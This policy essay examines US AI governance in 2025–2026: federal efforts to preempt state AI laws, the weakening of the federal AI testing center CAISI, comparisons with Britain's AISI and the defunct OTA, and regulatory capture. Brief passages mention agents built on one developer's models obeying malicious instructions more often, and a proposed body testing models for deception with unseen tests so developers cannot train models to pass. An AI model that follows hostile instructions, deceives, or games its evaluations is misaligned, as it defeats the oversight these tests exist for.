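- The Attorney General must create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
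- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list lose access to the broadband program's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after they have paid for building networks.
- Other agencies must consider whether they can withhold grants from states that pass or enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.

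The task force has existed since January 9, 2026, but it still has to persuade judges to block state laws. Farmer (2026) explains in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations Over State AI* that a state can keep enforcing a law until a court blocks it. One argument suggested in the order is that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms it affected were in other states.

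The funding condition can deter states even if no court has upheld it. Mondaq puts the non-deployment funds at about $21 billion. If a state expects $300 million of this and sees a one-in-ten chance of losing it, the expected loss is $30 million. A legislature planning to spend $5 million a year on an AI safety office might decide that the office wasn't worth the risk. The state could sue, because agencies generally need authority from Congress to add conditions to a grant, and the order itself applies the penalty only as far as federal law allows. But the state's budget office has to plan for the money before a judge rules.

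The order also told the president's advisers to draft a national law for Congress and not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. This limit applies only to the proposal to Congress, so the task force and the funding condition can still be used against such laws. News reports often describe it as a general exemption for child safety.

### The March framework and the FTC's statement

On March 20, 2026, the White House published three pages of recommendations to Congress, a little over 30 in all, which Kraus (2026) describes in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*. The White House recommends that states not regulate AI development, punish developers for what other people illegally do with their models, or "unduly burden" the use of AI for otherwise lawful activities. States could keep their zoning powers, rules for their own use of AI, and laws of "general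 applicability". Kraus points out that "general applicability" is ambiguous and that the exception might not cover a child safety law written specifically for chatbots.

The framework also recommends that Congress not create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. Combined with the ban on state regulation of development, this would leave the training of frontier models without a dedicated state or federal regulator. Agencies would still need enough technical skill to understand national security risks, so an evaluator like CAISI could continue.

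The framework has no legal force. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) said the framework was not tied to any bill and that Congress would probably find it extremely hard to pass anything similar, even under Republican control. Congress had passed no such law by the end of November.

On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on the policy statement that the executive order had demanded by March. The FTC (2026) reasons that a company deceives its customers by secretly distorting an AI system's answers for ideological ends. It argues that a state law forcing a company to do this would conflict with the federal ban on deception and so be "impliedly preempted". It gives Colorado's AI Act as an example.

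Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, had explained in February why courts would probably reject this. Congress can override state law by saying so, or by taking over a whole field, as it did with nuclear safety. The FTC Act does neither, and every state has its own consumer protection law. The only remaining argument is that a company cannot obey both laws. But courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless its purpose was clear, and the FTC Act's ban on deception is very general. Jung thinks the FTC would need to issue a formal rule, which takes much longer than a policy statement.

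The digital rights group EFF (2026) also objected that the statement would make the FTC a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that its vagueness would help officials put improper pressure on developers. The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even if the FTC adopts it and courts accept it, the statement would hardly affect most AI safety laws, because a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident doesn't change a model's answers.

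### Utah, Colorado and Connecticut

| | Utah HB 286 | Colorado AI Act | Connecticut SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage when opponents acted** | Bill in its first chamber | Law passed in 2024 but not yet in force | Committee hearing, then the governor's desk |
| **Pressure** | White House calls and a memo | Lawsuit by xAI, joined by the Justice Department | CCIA testimony and a request for a veto |
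| **Party in power** | Republican | Democratic | Democratic |
| **Outcome in 2026** | Died without a final vote | Legislature replaced it with a narrower law | Governor signed it |

Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety and child protection plans and report incidents to an existing state body, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which would have issued yearly reports. Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offenses, would have helped pay for enforcement, according to Better Utah. A House committee approved the bill 8 to 0 on January 27.

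The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, calls the bill "unfixable" without giving a legal reason. The list of dated actions in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House had put the bill on hold on February 5, a week before the memo. This conflicts with the usual account that the memo killed the bill, and with UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026), which places the hold a few days after the memo.

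The White House may still have caused the delay. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on February 15 that officials had spent two weeks urging the sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, not to advance the bill. A source said the officials had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, so Fiefia could not negotiate as Scott Wiener had in California. The House formally killed the bill on March 6.

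Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026) reported that Utah's House speaker said he understood the administration's concerns and promised to pass a separate bill on companion chatbots. The Republican governor, Spencer Cox, never had the chance to sign the original bill. He disagreed with the White House and wanted to leave regulation to the states, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

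Colorado's own leading officials had wanted to change the state's AI law for two years. The 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems, assess the systems' impact and run risk programs. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and soon called for a revision. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to defend and enforce it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025, a remark xAI (2026) quoted in its complaint. Legislators tried twice to rewrite the act but only delayed it until June 30, 2026.

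xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on April 24, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity. Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser had all asked to put the case on hold because the legislature would probably replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

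The state House passed the replacement 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The replacement drops the bias audits and the diversity exemption. Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and keep records. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives a starting date of January 1, 2027, but notes that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

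The lawsuit probably helped the rewrite pass, since the third attempt succeeded after two had failed. But it can't be the main cause, because the campaign to rewrite the law began long before the executive order. The FTC still objected to the revised law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

In Connecticut, CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing on March 4. On May 7 it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill and warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Broadband Breakfast reported that Lamont signed it anyway.

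Party is the obvious explanation for the different outcomes in Utah and Connecticut. Utah's Republican leaders had reasons to stay on good terms with a Republican president, while CCIA, a trade association, could offer Connecticut's Democratic governor little except its argument. But the opponents in Utah also had an easier task. They only needed the House to do nothing, so no legislator had to vote against protecting children. CCIA needed the governor to publicly reject a bill that his own party's legislature had just passed. Colorado's experience suggests that outside pressure works best against a law that the state's own officials doubt.

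The three cases differ in too many ways for us to know which factor mattered most. A better test would be a Republican legislature voting on a similar bill despite a White House memo. Such a vote may happen, since Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that Republican lawmakers in other states signed a joint letter protesting the pressure on Utah.

### What the courts have decided

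By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling on whether federal law overrides a state AI law. Broadband Breakfast listed that question among those still open for the next Congress. The Colorado order did not decide the question, because the judge paused enforcement without considering whether the law was valid.

The most relevant decision came in a private lawsuit over California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI asked a federal court to block the law temporarily, partly on the ground that it forced the company to speak. The court refused, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The refusal is not a final judgment. Laws like California's SB 53 also work mainly by making developers publish information, so this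 appeal matters more for them than the dispute over bias in Colorado.

### What a federal floor would change

In November, Trahan proposed floor preemption, which would displace only weaker state laws. It would change little for a state regulator with strict rules, and people in states with no AI law would gain the federal protections.

A federal floor would give industry much less than the full preemption it wanted. Under full preemption, developers would accept federal audits and incident reports in exchange for an end to state ones. Under a floor, they would accept the federal duties and may still face stricter ones in California or New York, so they would have to keep lobbying in every state. They might gain something in undecided states, where legislators could conclude that the federal law was enough.

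Unless Congress names someone else, judges will have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal rule, which can be hard even for a single duty. Suppose a state requires developers to publish the full results of tests that measure whether their models can help someone make biological weapons, while the federal rule lets them redact the dangerous parts. A consumer group would call the state law more protective because it gives the public more information. A developer could reply that it protects people less, since attackers can read the full results too.

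Congress could settle who decides by copying the Clean Air Act. Under that law, California may set its own car emission standards if it determines that, taken together, they are at least as protective as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency must then grant a waiver unless it finds one of a few faults listed in the law. The state therefore makes the first judgment, and an individual standard can be weaker than its federal equivalent if the whole set is at least as protective. Hung (2026) proposes a similar combination of federal baselines and waivers for AI.

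Requiring a waiver, however, adds another veto point. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions of Congress that cancelled three of California's waivers, and the state sued to restore them. A state AI safety body would be more secure if its rules stayed in force until a court found them weaker than the federal ones. But developers would then have to follow both sets of rules during a lawsuit that could last for years.

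## Cutting an existing body's staff, budget and mandate

Repealing the statute that authorizes a federal body requires getting past the same veto points its supporters once faced. A president who can't get the statute repealed can leave it in place and disable the body, mostly with existing presidential powers.

### How a government disables a body

Suppose the fictional Frontier Inspection Board has opened with 60 staff and a budget of $30 million a year, and a new president dislikes it. He can start by not nominating anyone to lead it. An acting head can keep the office open, but developers know she will leave soon and may drag out any dispute until she does.

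The president can dismiss staff, which hurts a new body more than an old one. Most federal employees start with a probationary period of a year or two, during which the government can fire them fairly easily. If the president fires every probationary worker, a bureau where one employee in 20 is new loses 5% of its staff, while the Board, where 45 of the 60 employees are new, loses 75%.

Moving an office can have much the same effect. In 2019 the Agriculture Department moved two research agencies from Washington to the Kansas City area, and most of the employees it told to relocate left the agencies instead. A House committee described the agencies a year later as "shells of their former selves", a phrase the law professor David Noll (2022) quotes in *Administrative Sabotage*.

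A president can keep an agency from spending its money by waiting until late in the fiscal year to ask Congress to cancel it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets the president freeze funds for 45 days while Congress considers such a request. Many agencies' funds for the year expire on September 30, so if the president sends the request at the end of August, the money can expire before the 45 days are up, even if Congress never votes. The Trump administration did this in 2025 with about $5 billion in foreign aid. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, considers the tactic illegal.

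He can also change what the staff work on. The Board's statute would stop him from cancelling its duties, but he could have its inspectors spend the year writing a report on foreign competitors instead of carrying out inspections.

A president can also appoint a head of the body who opposes its work. Mick Mulvaney, who had sponsored a bill to abolish the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, took charge of it in late 2017 and requested no money to run it.

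### When reorganising becomes sabotage

Every government moves staff around and changes priorities, so it is hard to tell when this becomes an attack on the body. In *Structural Deregulation* (2021), Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs focus on what an agency can still do. They define structural deregulation as presidential actions that weaken an agency's staffing, leadership, resources, expertise or reputation, in contrast to "substantive" deregulation, which repeals or weakens particular rules.

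An agency usually has to go through rulemaking again to repeal a rule, but it can usually lose its ten best engineers without having to publish anything. The main statute on agency procedure exempts "agency management or personnel" from its rulemaking requirements, and courts generally treat the president as outside that statute. The next government can restore a repealed rule through another rulemaking. It can also advertise the ten jobs, but it can't quickly replace people who knew how the work was done. Freeman and Jacobs call the first Trump administration perhaps the most extreme recent case, but they also cite Ronald Reagan and Richard Nixon, who refused to spend money Congress had granted. They point out that a president of either party could use the same methods.

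Noll says an agency commits sabotage when it deliberately tries to kill or nullify a program that Congress has charged it with running. A tax service that neglects Congress's order to audit 10,000 rich taxpayers a year is slacking, but if it also fires everyone who could do the audits, it is committing sabotage, because a later head can't simply resume the work. He says presidents do this because they find it very hard to get Congress to repeal a program, while Congress has over the years given agencies, and so presidents, a great deal of power over how programs run.

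Officials accused of sabotage sometimes reply that the president's voters wanted the change. Noll answers that Congress as a whole represents practically the same voters, and that a statute has already survived objections from all sides. This answer is fair where the statute is clear, but weaker where Congress left the agency a lot of discretion, since a new president is entitled to use that discretion differently. Noll also accepts that sabotage can occasionally be right, and gives the example of a president undermining the Fugitive Slave Act.

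Motive is difficult to prove because an official can nearly always say that a cut saves money or that a move brings staff closer to the people they serve, and judges are reluctant to question officials about their intentions. Outside observers can therefore apply Freeman and Jacobs's approach more easily, since they can count vacancies, budgets and published reports. But this approach can't distinguish an attack from an honest reorganisation that went badly. Noll would deal with the problem in advance, through the design of each program, because new procedures for all agencies would also slow down the ones doing their jobs.

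Noll's definition applies only to programs that Congress has enacted, and neither the American nor the British AI safety institute has its own statute. A government that closed either one would therefore not be defying the legislature, though it might be making a mistake.

### The American institute, 2023 to 2025

MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* traces the US AI Safety Institute to President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023. The order gave NIST work on AI testing but did not name an institute. Two days later, the Commerce Department announced an institute to do much of that work.

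Free-market critics objected that the executive branch had built an AI agency without asking Congress. This was a weak legal argument, because Congress had already told NIST to develop voluntary AI standards, and a government laboratory needs no special power to test a product with its maker's agreement. But no law had established the institute or set its size, so no law prevented a president from closing it. In October 2024, more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to establish the institute in law by the end of the year, but Congress did not do so.

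President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The institute stayed open because the Commerce Department could keep running it under NIST's existing powers. But the revocation ended a separate requirement that developers report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. After that, the institute's access to models depended entirely on agreements like those OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024.

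Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. That month the government sent no institute staff to the international AI summit in Paris. News reports also said NIST was preparing to fire up to 500 probationary workers, which alarmed the institute's staff because nearly all of them were recent hires. NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people than that, but the threat of dismissal alone can lead some staff to leave a body like this, since people who can test frontier models can probably find better-paid jobs at the companies that build them.

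On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had no power to censor or regulate. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the renamed body's main role as "more or less the same".

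That was largely right. CAISI kept the institute's old tasks but put new emphasis on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on foreign AI systems, including any hidden backdoors. It was also to represent the United States against "burdensome" foreign regulation, which is unusual work for a testing laboratory. That autumn, CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much more likely to obey malicious instructions than agents built on American models. The evaluation was real testing, and its findings also suited an administration competing with China.

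### A year without a settled head

The more damaging changes came in 2026, after CAISI had apparently adapted to the new administration. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, within days of his arrival. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. Ruling people out for having worked at AI developers would exclude many of the best candidates, because few others have tested frontier models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, who came from the Energy Department, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, who already ran NIST, became acting director as well.

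The Commerce Department announced CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. By May 11 the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The agreements apparently survived, since Financial Express still listed all three companies as CAISI partners after Fall left.

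On June 2 President Trump signed an AI security order that ruled out mandatory licensing. It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources. The same sources said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally.

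Members of Congress began asking about the pause in August, and in November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had still not resumed publishing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, Trump ordered agencies in September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This is presumably why CAISI became CAISSI, its third name, in October.

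Under the October plan to bring the center closer to the White House, three senior officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to a Commerce official cited by CNA, Lutnick had himself invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center.

| | Institute in 2024 | Center in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | US AI Safety Institute | CAISSI, after a year as CAISI |
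| **Budget** | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Agreements** | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| **Subject of tests** | Safety broadly, including misuse and reliability | Mainly national security risks, plus foreign models |
| **Public evaluations** | Yes, some jointly with the British institute | None since the halt in June |
| **Head** | Its own director | Acting director who also runs NIST |

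Judging by the table, the name changes seem to have made little difference. CAISI continued much of its earlier work under its second name, and it stopped publishing months before it got its third. It can also test models from more companies than it could in 2024, but only as long as those companies agree to it.

A government that wants a body to fall behind its work can leave its budget flat as the work grows. CAISI's budget was never cut. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts it at $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years. If CAISI spent the whole budget on its partners, it would have had $5 million for each of the first two but would have only $2 million for each of the current five, with nothing left for examining foreign models.

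Losing public reports matters more for an evaluator than for a regulator, because an evaluator can pressure a developer only by telling others what it found. CAISI can still tell other officials, who may act on the findings, but customers, investors, state regulators and most of Congress no longer find out. A developer that gets a bad result in private has less reason to fix the problem quickly.

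The case for secrecy is that a detailed report on how well a model hacks power companies could help attackers choose a tool, and that some tests use classified information. These concerns justify delaying such a report or removing parts of it, but they are a poor reason to stop publishing altogether. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter also pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

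Even setting aside the missing statute, rivalry between offices seems a better explanation than sabotage, with Cairncross and his allies wanting the testing nearer to the security agencies. Kratsios, the president's science adviser and one of the officials taking control of CAISI, told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". A president trying to shut down the center would be unlikely to let him ask for that. The rivalry could still harm CAISI about as much as sabotage would. A House bill introduced in November would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) for review before release. If it passed, CAISI could lose its most important work to a larger and more secretive organisation.

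CAISI also has supporters. OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's power and asked them to increase its funding. Representative Obernolte thinks it needs about $100 million a year. But he withdrew his House committee amendment to provide that much because he couldn't say exactly what the center would need, even though the committee's senior Democrat would have supported him. None of these supporters had much to lose if CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million.

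### The British institute

The British AISI started in almost the same position. It grew out of a government taskforce, opened in November 2023 as part of a ministry, and has no statutory basis. The government that founded it lost an election eight months later. In February 2025 the new government's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, nearly four months before Lutnick dropped "Safety" from the name of the American institute. Kyle told the British institute to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

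AISI has nevertheless fared much better than CAISI. It reports funding of about £66 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's, and more than 100 technical staff. It has kept publishing, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. It gives away Inspect, the software it built to run such tests, and has started a fund of over £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems under control.

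AISI's larger budget is the most obvious reason for the difference. It pays for dozens of researchers, so AISI could lose a few without losing a whole line of work, whereas one resignation from a team of a dozen may end its biology testing. AISI also received the money early, before anyone had a reason to oppose it. British departments usually receive budgets that cover several years, while CAISI's supporters have to secure its funding every year.

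AISI also faced less political opposition than the American institute. A Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, created it, and a Labour government kept it, so neither large party could easily call it the other's project. The American institute was associated with Biden's order, which Trump campaigned against. AISI also brings Britain prestige. Most frontier developers are American, and a respected laboratory gives British ministers something to offer them. American officials need such a laboratory less because they already have influence over those companies.

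Kyle's change of focus may have protected AISI too, because it dropped the subjects most likely to provoke Washington while barely affecting AISI's testing. But people harmed by biased systems lost a public body that might have examined those systems. Lutnick's similar change didn't protect CAISI, so narrowing a body's mission is not enough without funding and stable leadership.

In 2025 the British prime minister appointed AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, as his AI adviser, and AISI continued to publish. Closeness to the head of government was therefore not in itself the problem in the United States. It matters more whether the people who take charge let a body report results they dislike.

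Still, no British government hostile to AISI has taken office. If one did, a minister could close AISI without a vote in Parliament, because no statute protects it. AISI's better record shows that an executive body can do well under two friendly governments, which is much easier than surviving a hostile one.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The American Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed even though it had the legal protection that both institutes lack. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to explain science and technology to legislators. By the early 1990s it had about 200 staff, including temporary staff, and a budget of $22 million a year. It produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defense. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, half from each chamber, chose which studies to approve.

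Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they decided to start with Congress itself. The following year, the bill that funds Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) money only to close down, which it did at the end of September 1995. The statute that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could reopen it with a single appropriation, but it has not done so in more than 30 years. A House committee approved $6 million in 2019, but the Senate didn't agree. Congress instead encouraged the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to enlarge its own technology team.

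Critics complained that a full OTA study often took more than a year, by which time the relevant vote might be over. They also said OTA repeated work that bodies such as the GAO, the National Academies or the Congressional Research Service could do. Some conservatives thought it was biased, particularly after its work in the 1980s cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles.

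People who design expert bodies usually conclude that good work doesn't protect an agency unless it has a constituency that would fight for it. OTA's history offers good support for this view. Political scientist Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) describes how OTA learned to be neutral in order to survive under a bipartisan board. Neutral reports are useful to both sides but give neither a strong reason to defend the office that wrote them. OTA also worked mainly for committees, so many ordinary members rarely dealt with it, whereas the Congressional Research Service, which survived, helped every member's office every week.

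But OTA had defenders. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican and former head of a glass company, led an effort to save it, and the House voted to keep a smaller version with money taken from the Library of Congress. The Senate narrowly refused. If a few senators had voted differently, OTA would have survived and we would have drawn the opposite lesson.

The timing also counts against the usual explanation. OTA had lacked a large constituency for more than 20 years, and it had been slow and unpopular with some conservatives for much of that time. None of this changed in 1994, but the election brought in a new majority that needed something to cut. OTA took only about 1% of the money Congress spent on itself, so closing it saved very little. Still, it was a complete agency with its own line in the budget, and closing it let the new leaders say they had abolished one. The election also removed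 the Democratic committee chairs who used OTA most, so OTA suddenly lost the constituency it did have.

Republicans also disliked some of the GAO's work, and Congress cut its budget by about a quarter over two years. But Congress didn't abolish the GAO, which was many times larger than OTA and whose audits helped members of both parties find waste. So a constituency would probably not have spared OTA a cut in 1995, but it might have kept the office from closing.

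Having many kinds of users may protect an agency better than having a few loyal ones. OTA's users were few and powerful, which worked well until they lost power in the 1994 election. CAISI now similarly depends on a few companies and a few members of Congress. If OpenAI changed its mind, or Obernolte lost his seat, it isn't obvious who would take their place. State regulators, insurers and companies that buy AI systems could use CAISI's test results in their ordinary work, and would notice if the results stopped coming. They can't use them while the center publishes nothing.

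## Capture, self-regulation and voluntary pledges

A company that dislikes oversight may still prefer a friendly AI safety body to none. The company gains official approval. It also gains political cover, because legislators who see a body in place may turn to other problems.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a bad accident will lead Congress to create a strict regulator, which would cost the company $2 billion. Its expected loss is $600 million. A friendly body would cost it $100 million in fees and staff time, but would reassure enough legislators to cut that chance to 10%. The expected loss, including the $100 million, falls to $300 million, so the company should campaign for the friendly body.

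A company can also have a more respectable reason to favor oversight. If it might receive an improvised government order at any time, it could gain from almost any regular procedure, even a demanding one. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that both companies called these interventions excessive.

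### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and governments run it mainly for the industries' benefit. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and support prices. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since 1938. He also found that states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s tended to be stricter where railways made short hauls, on which trucks could compete with them, and looser where farmers owned many trucks.

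The R Street Institute's warning about large AI developers' "bootlegger" motives is a version of Stigler's theory. But an industry can also capture a regulator by weakening it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this corrosive capture, and it suits a company that has more to fear from inspections than from new competitors.

Carpenter and the historian David Moss thought that people accused regulators of capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they set a stricter test. An accuser has to say what the public interest required, in a way that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. The accuser also has to show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. Companies liking a rule is not enough to show capture, since the public may benefit from it too.

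The halt in CAISI's public evaluations shows how hard it is to establish capture. A developer with a bad result benefits when that result isn't published, but reports attribute the halt to officials in other government offices, and OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power. On present evidence, the halt did harm but was not capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulator still does more good than harm. Opponents who cite the risk of capture as a reason not to create a body usually assume strong capture. A compromised tester that catches one in three dangerous models is still worth having, unless people become less careful because they think it catches them all.

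### Research on AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked experts how the industry influences American AI policy. Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. These are the channels of influence that came up most often:

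| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| **Advocacy** | Taking part directly, for example by lobbying | 13 |
| **Academic capture** | Influencing the researchers whom policymakers consult | 10 |
| **Information management** | Controlling which facts reach policymakers | 9 |
| **Cultural capture through status** | Benefiting from officials' deference to admired people | 7 |
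| **Media capture** | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts worried about weak regulation or none, which is the opposite of Stigler's main concern. Most also did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

The counts reflect which channels experts noticed, and a channel can come up in 15 interviews because it is easy to see rather than because it worked. Wei also showed the interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, which probably made some answers more likely. He invited nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the sample lacked the people who would know most about the companies' tactics. The experts also disagreed about what capture would damage, naming 14 goals for AI regulation. Wei and colleagues defend the small sample on the grounds that few people worked on AI regulation at the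 time. The interviews also predate the fights over SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the federal bills.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues more generally in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety rules are vulnerable to capture and that their supporters should plan for it. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, describes one way capture could happen, in which developers' own safety techniques work as tools of legal influence. A company that develops a way to evaluate its models also supplies a definition of "safe", and an official with nothing better may adopt it. Oversight then moves toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. Yew and Judge do not need to assume bad faith, because a sincere safety team would have the same effect, so their argument has trouble meeting the last part of Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires intent.

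Companies' written comments to federal agencies are an obvious place to test whether they win by controlling information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. They kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and files they couldn't read. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its work against 101 comments they had labelled by hand.

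Tran and colleagues found that, for comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and more legal sources. All kinds of commenters cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations made more than half of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture the flow of information.

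The word "alone" matters because a company can describe its unpublished test results without citing anything, or explain them to an official in conversation. The study also measures only the evidence people sent to agencies, not what agencies did with it. Earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But one author, Love, studied 854 federal rules and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it changed nothing in the binding text. Agencies may cite well-resourced commenters mainly to protect themselves in court.

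### Borrowed models, staff and tests

An AI safety body can buy access to a model that is already on sale, but it needs the developer's help to test a model before release or without the safeguards that ordinary users face. It needs that help most for models that a developer uses only internally. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that developers currently give access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, and one release at a time.

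A developer that controls an evaluator's access to its models can influence the evaluator without lobbying. Suppose an evaluator tests models from five companies and publishes a harsh report on one. That company then provides its next model late, with less computing time and a stricter confidentiality agreement. It has broken no law. Outsiders would not see a threat, and the company may not have intended one, but the evaluator's director may word the next report more cautiously.

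The body also needs people who can test frontier models, most of whom work for the companies or could, and it has to use methods that the companies largely invented. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon score near the top of a test, and its scores then no longer distinguish between them. A system may also have changed since it was certified. An inspector who doubted a developer's method would often have no accepted alternative to compare it with.

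Older regulators had milder versions of these problems. The FDA relies on trials that drug companies run, but it can refuse to approve a drug if the data are inadequate. An evaluator that needs a company's consent to test its product has no power to withhold approval.

### Three versions of an industry-funded body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed making this dependence official. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulator. Developers would at first send it their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. According to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*, the body would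 at first revise its tests every quarter, and eventually write some that developers had not seen, so that they couldn't train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough.

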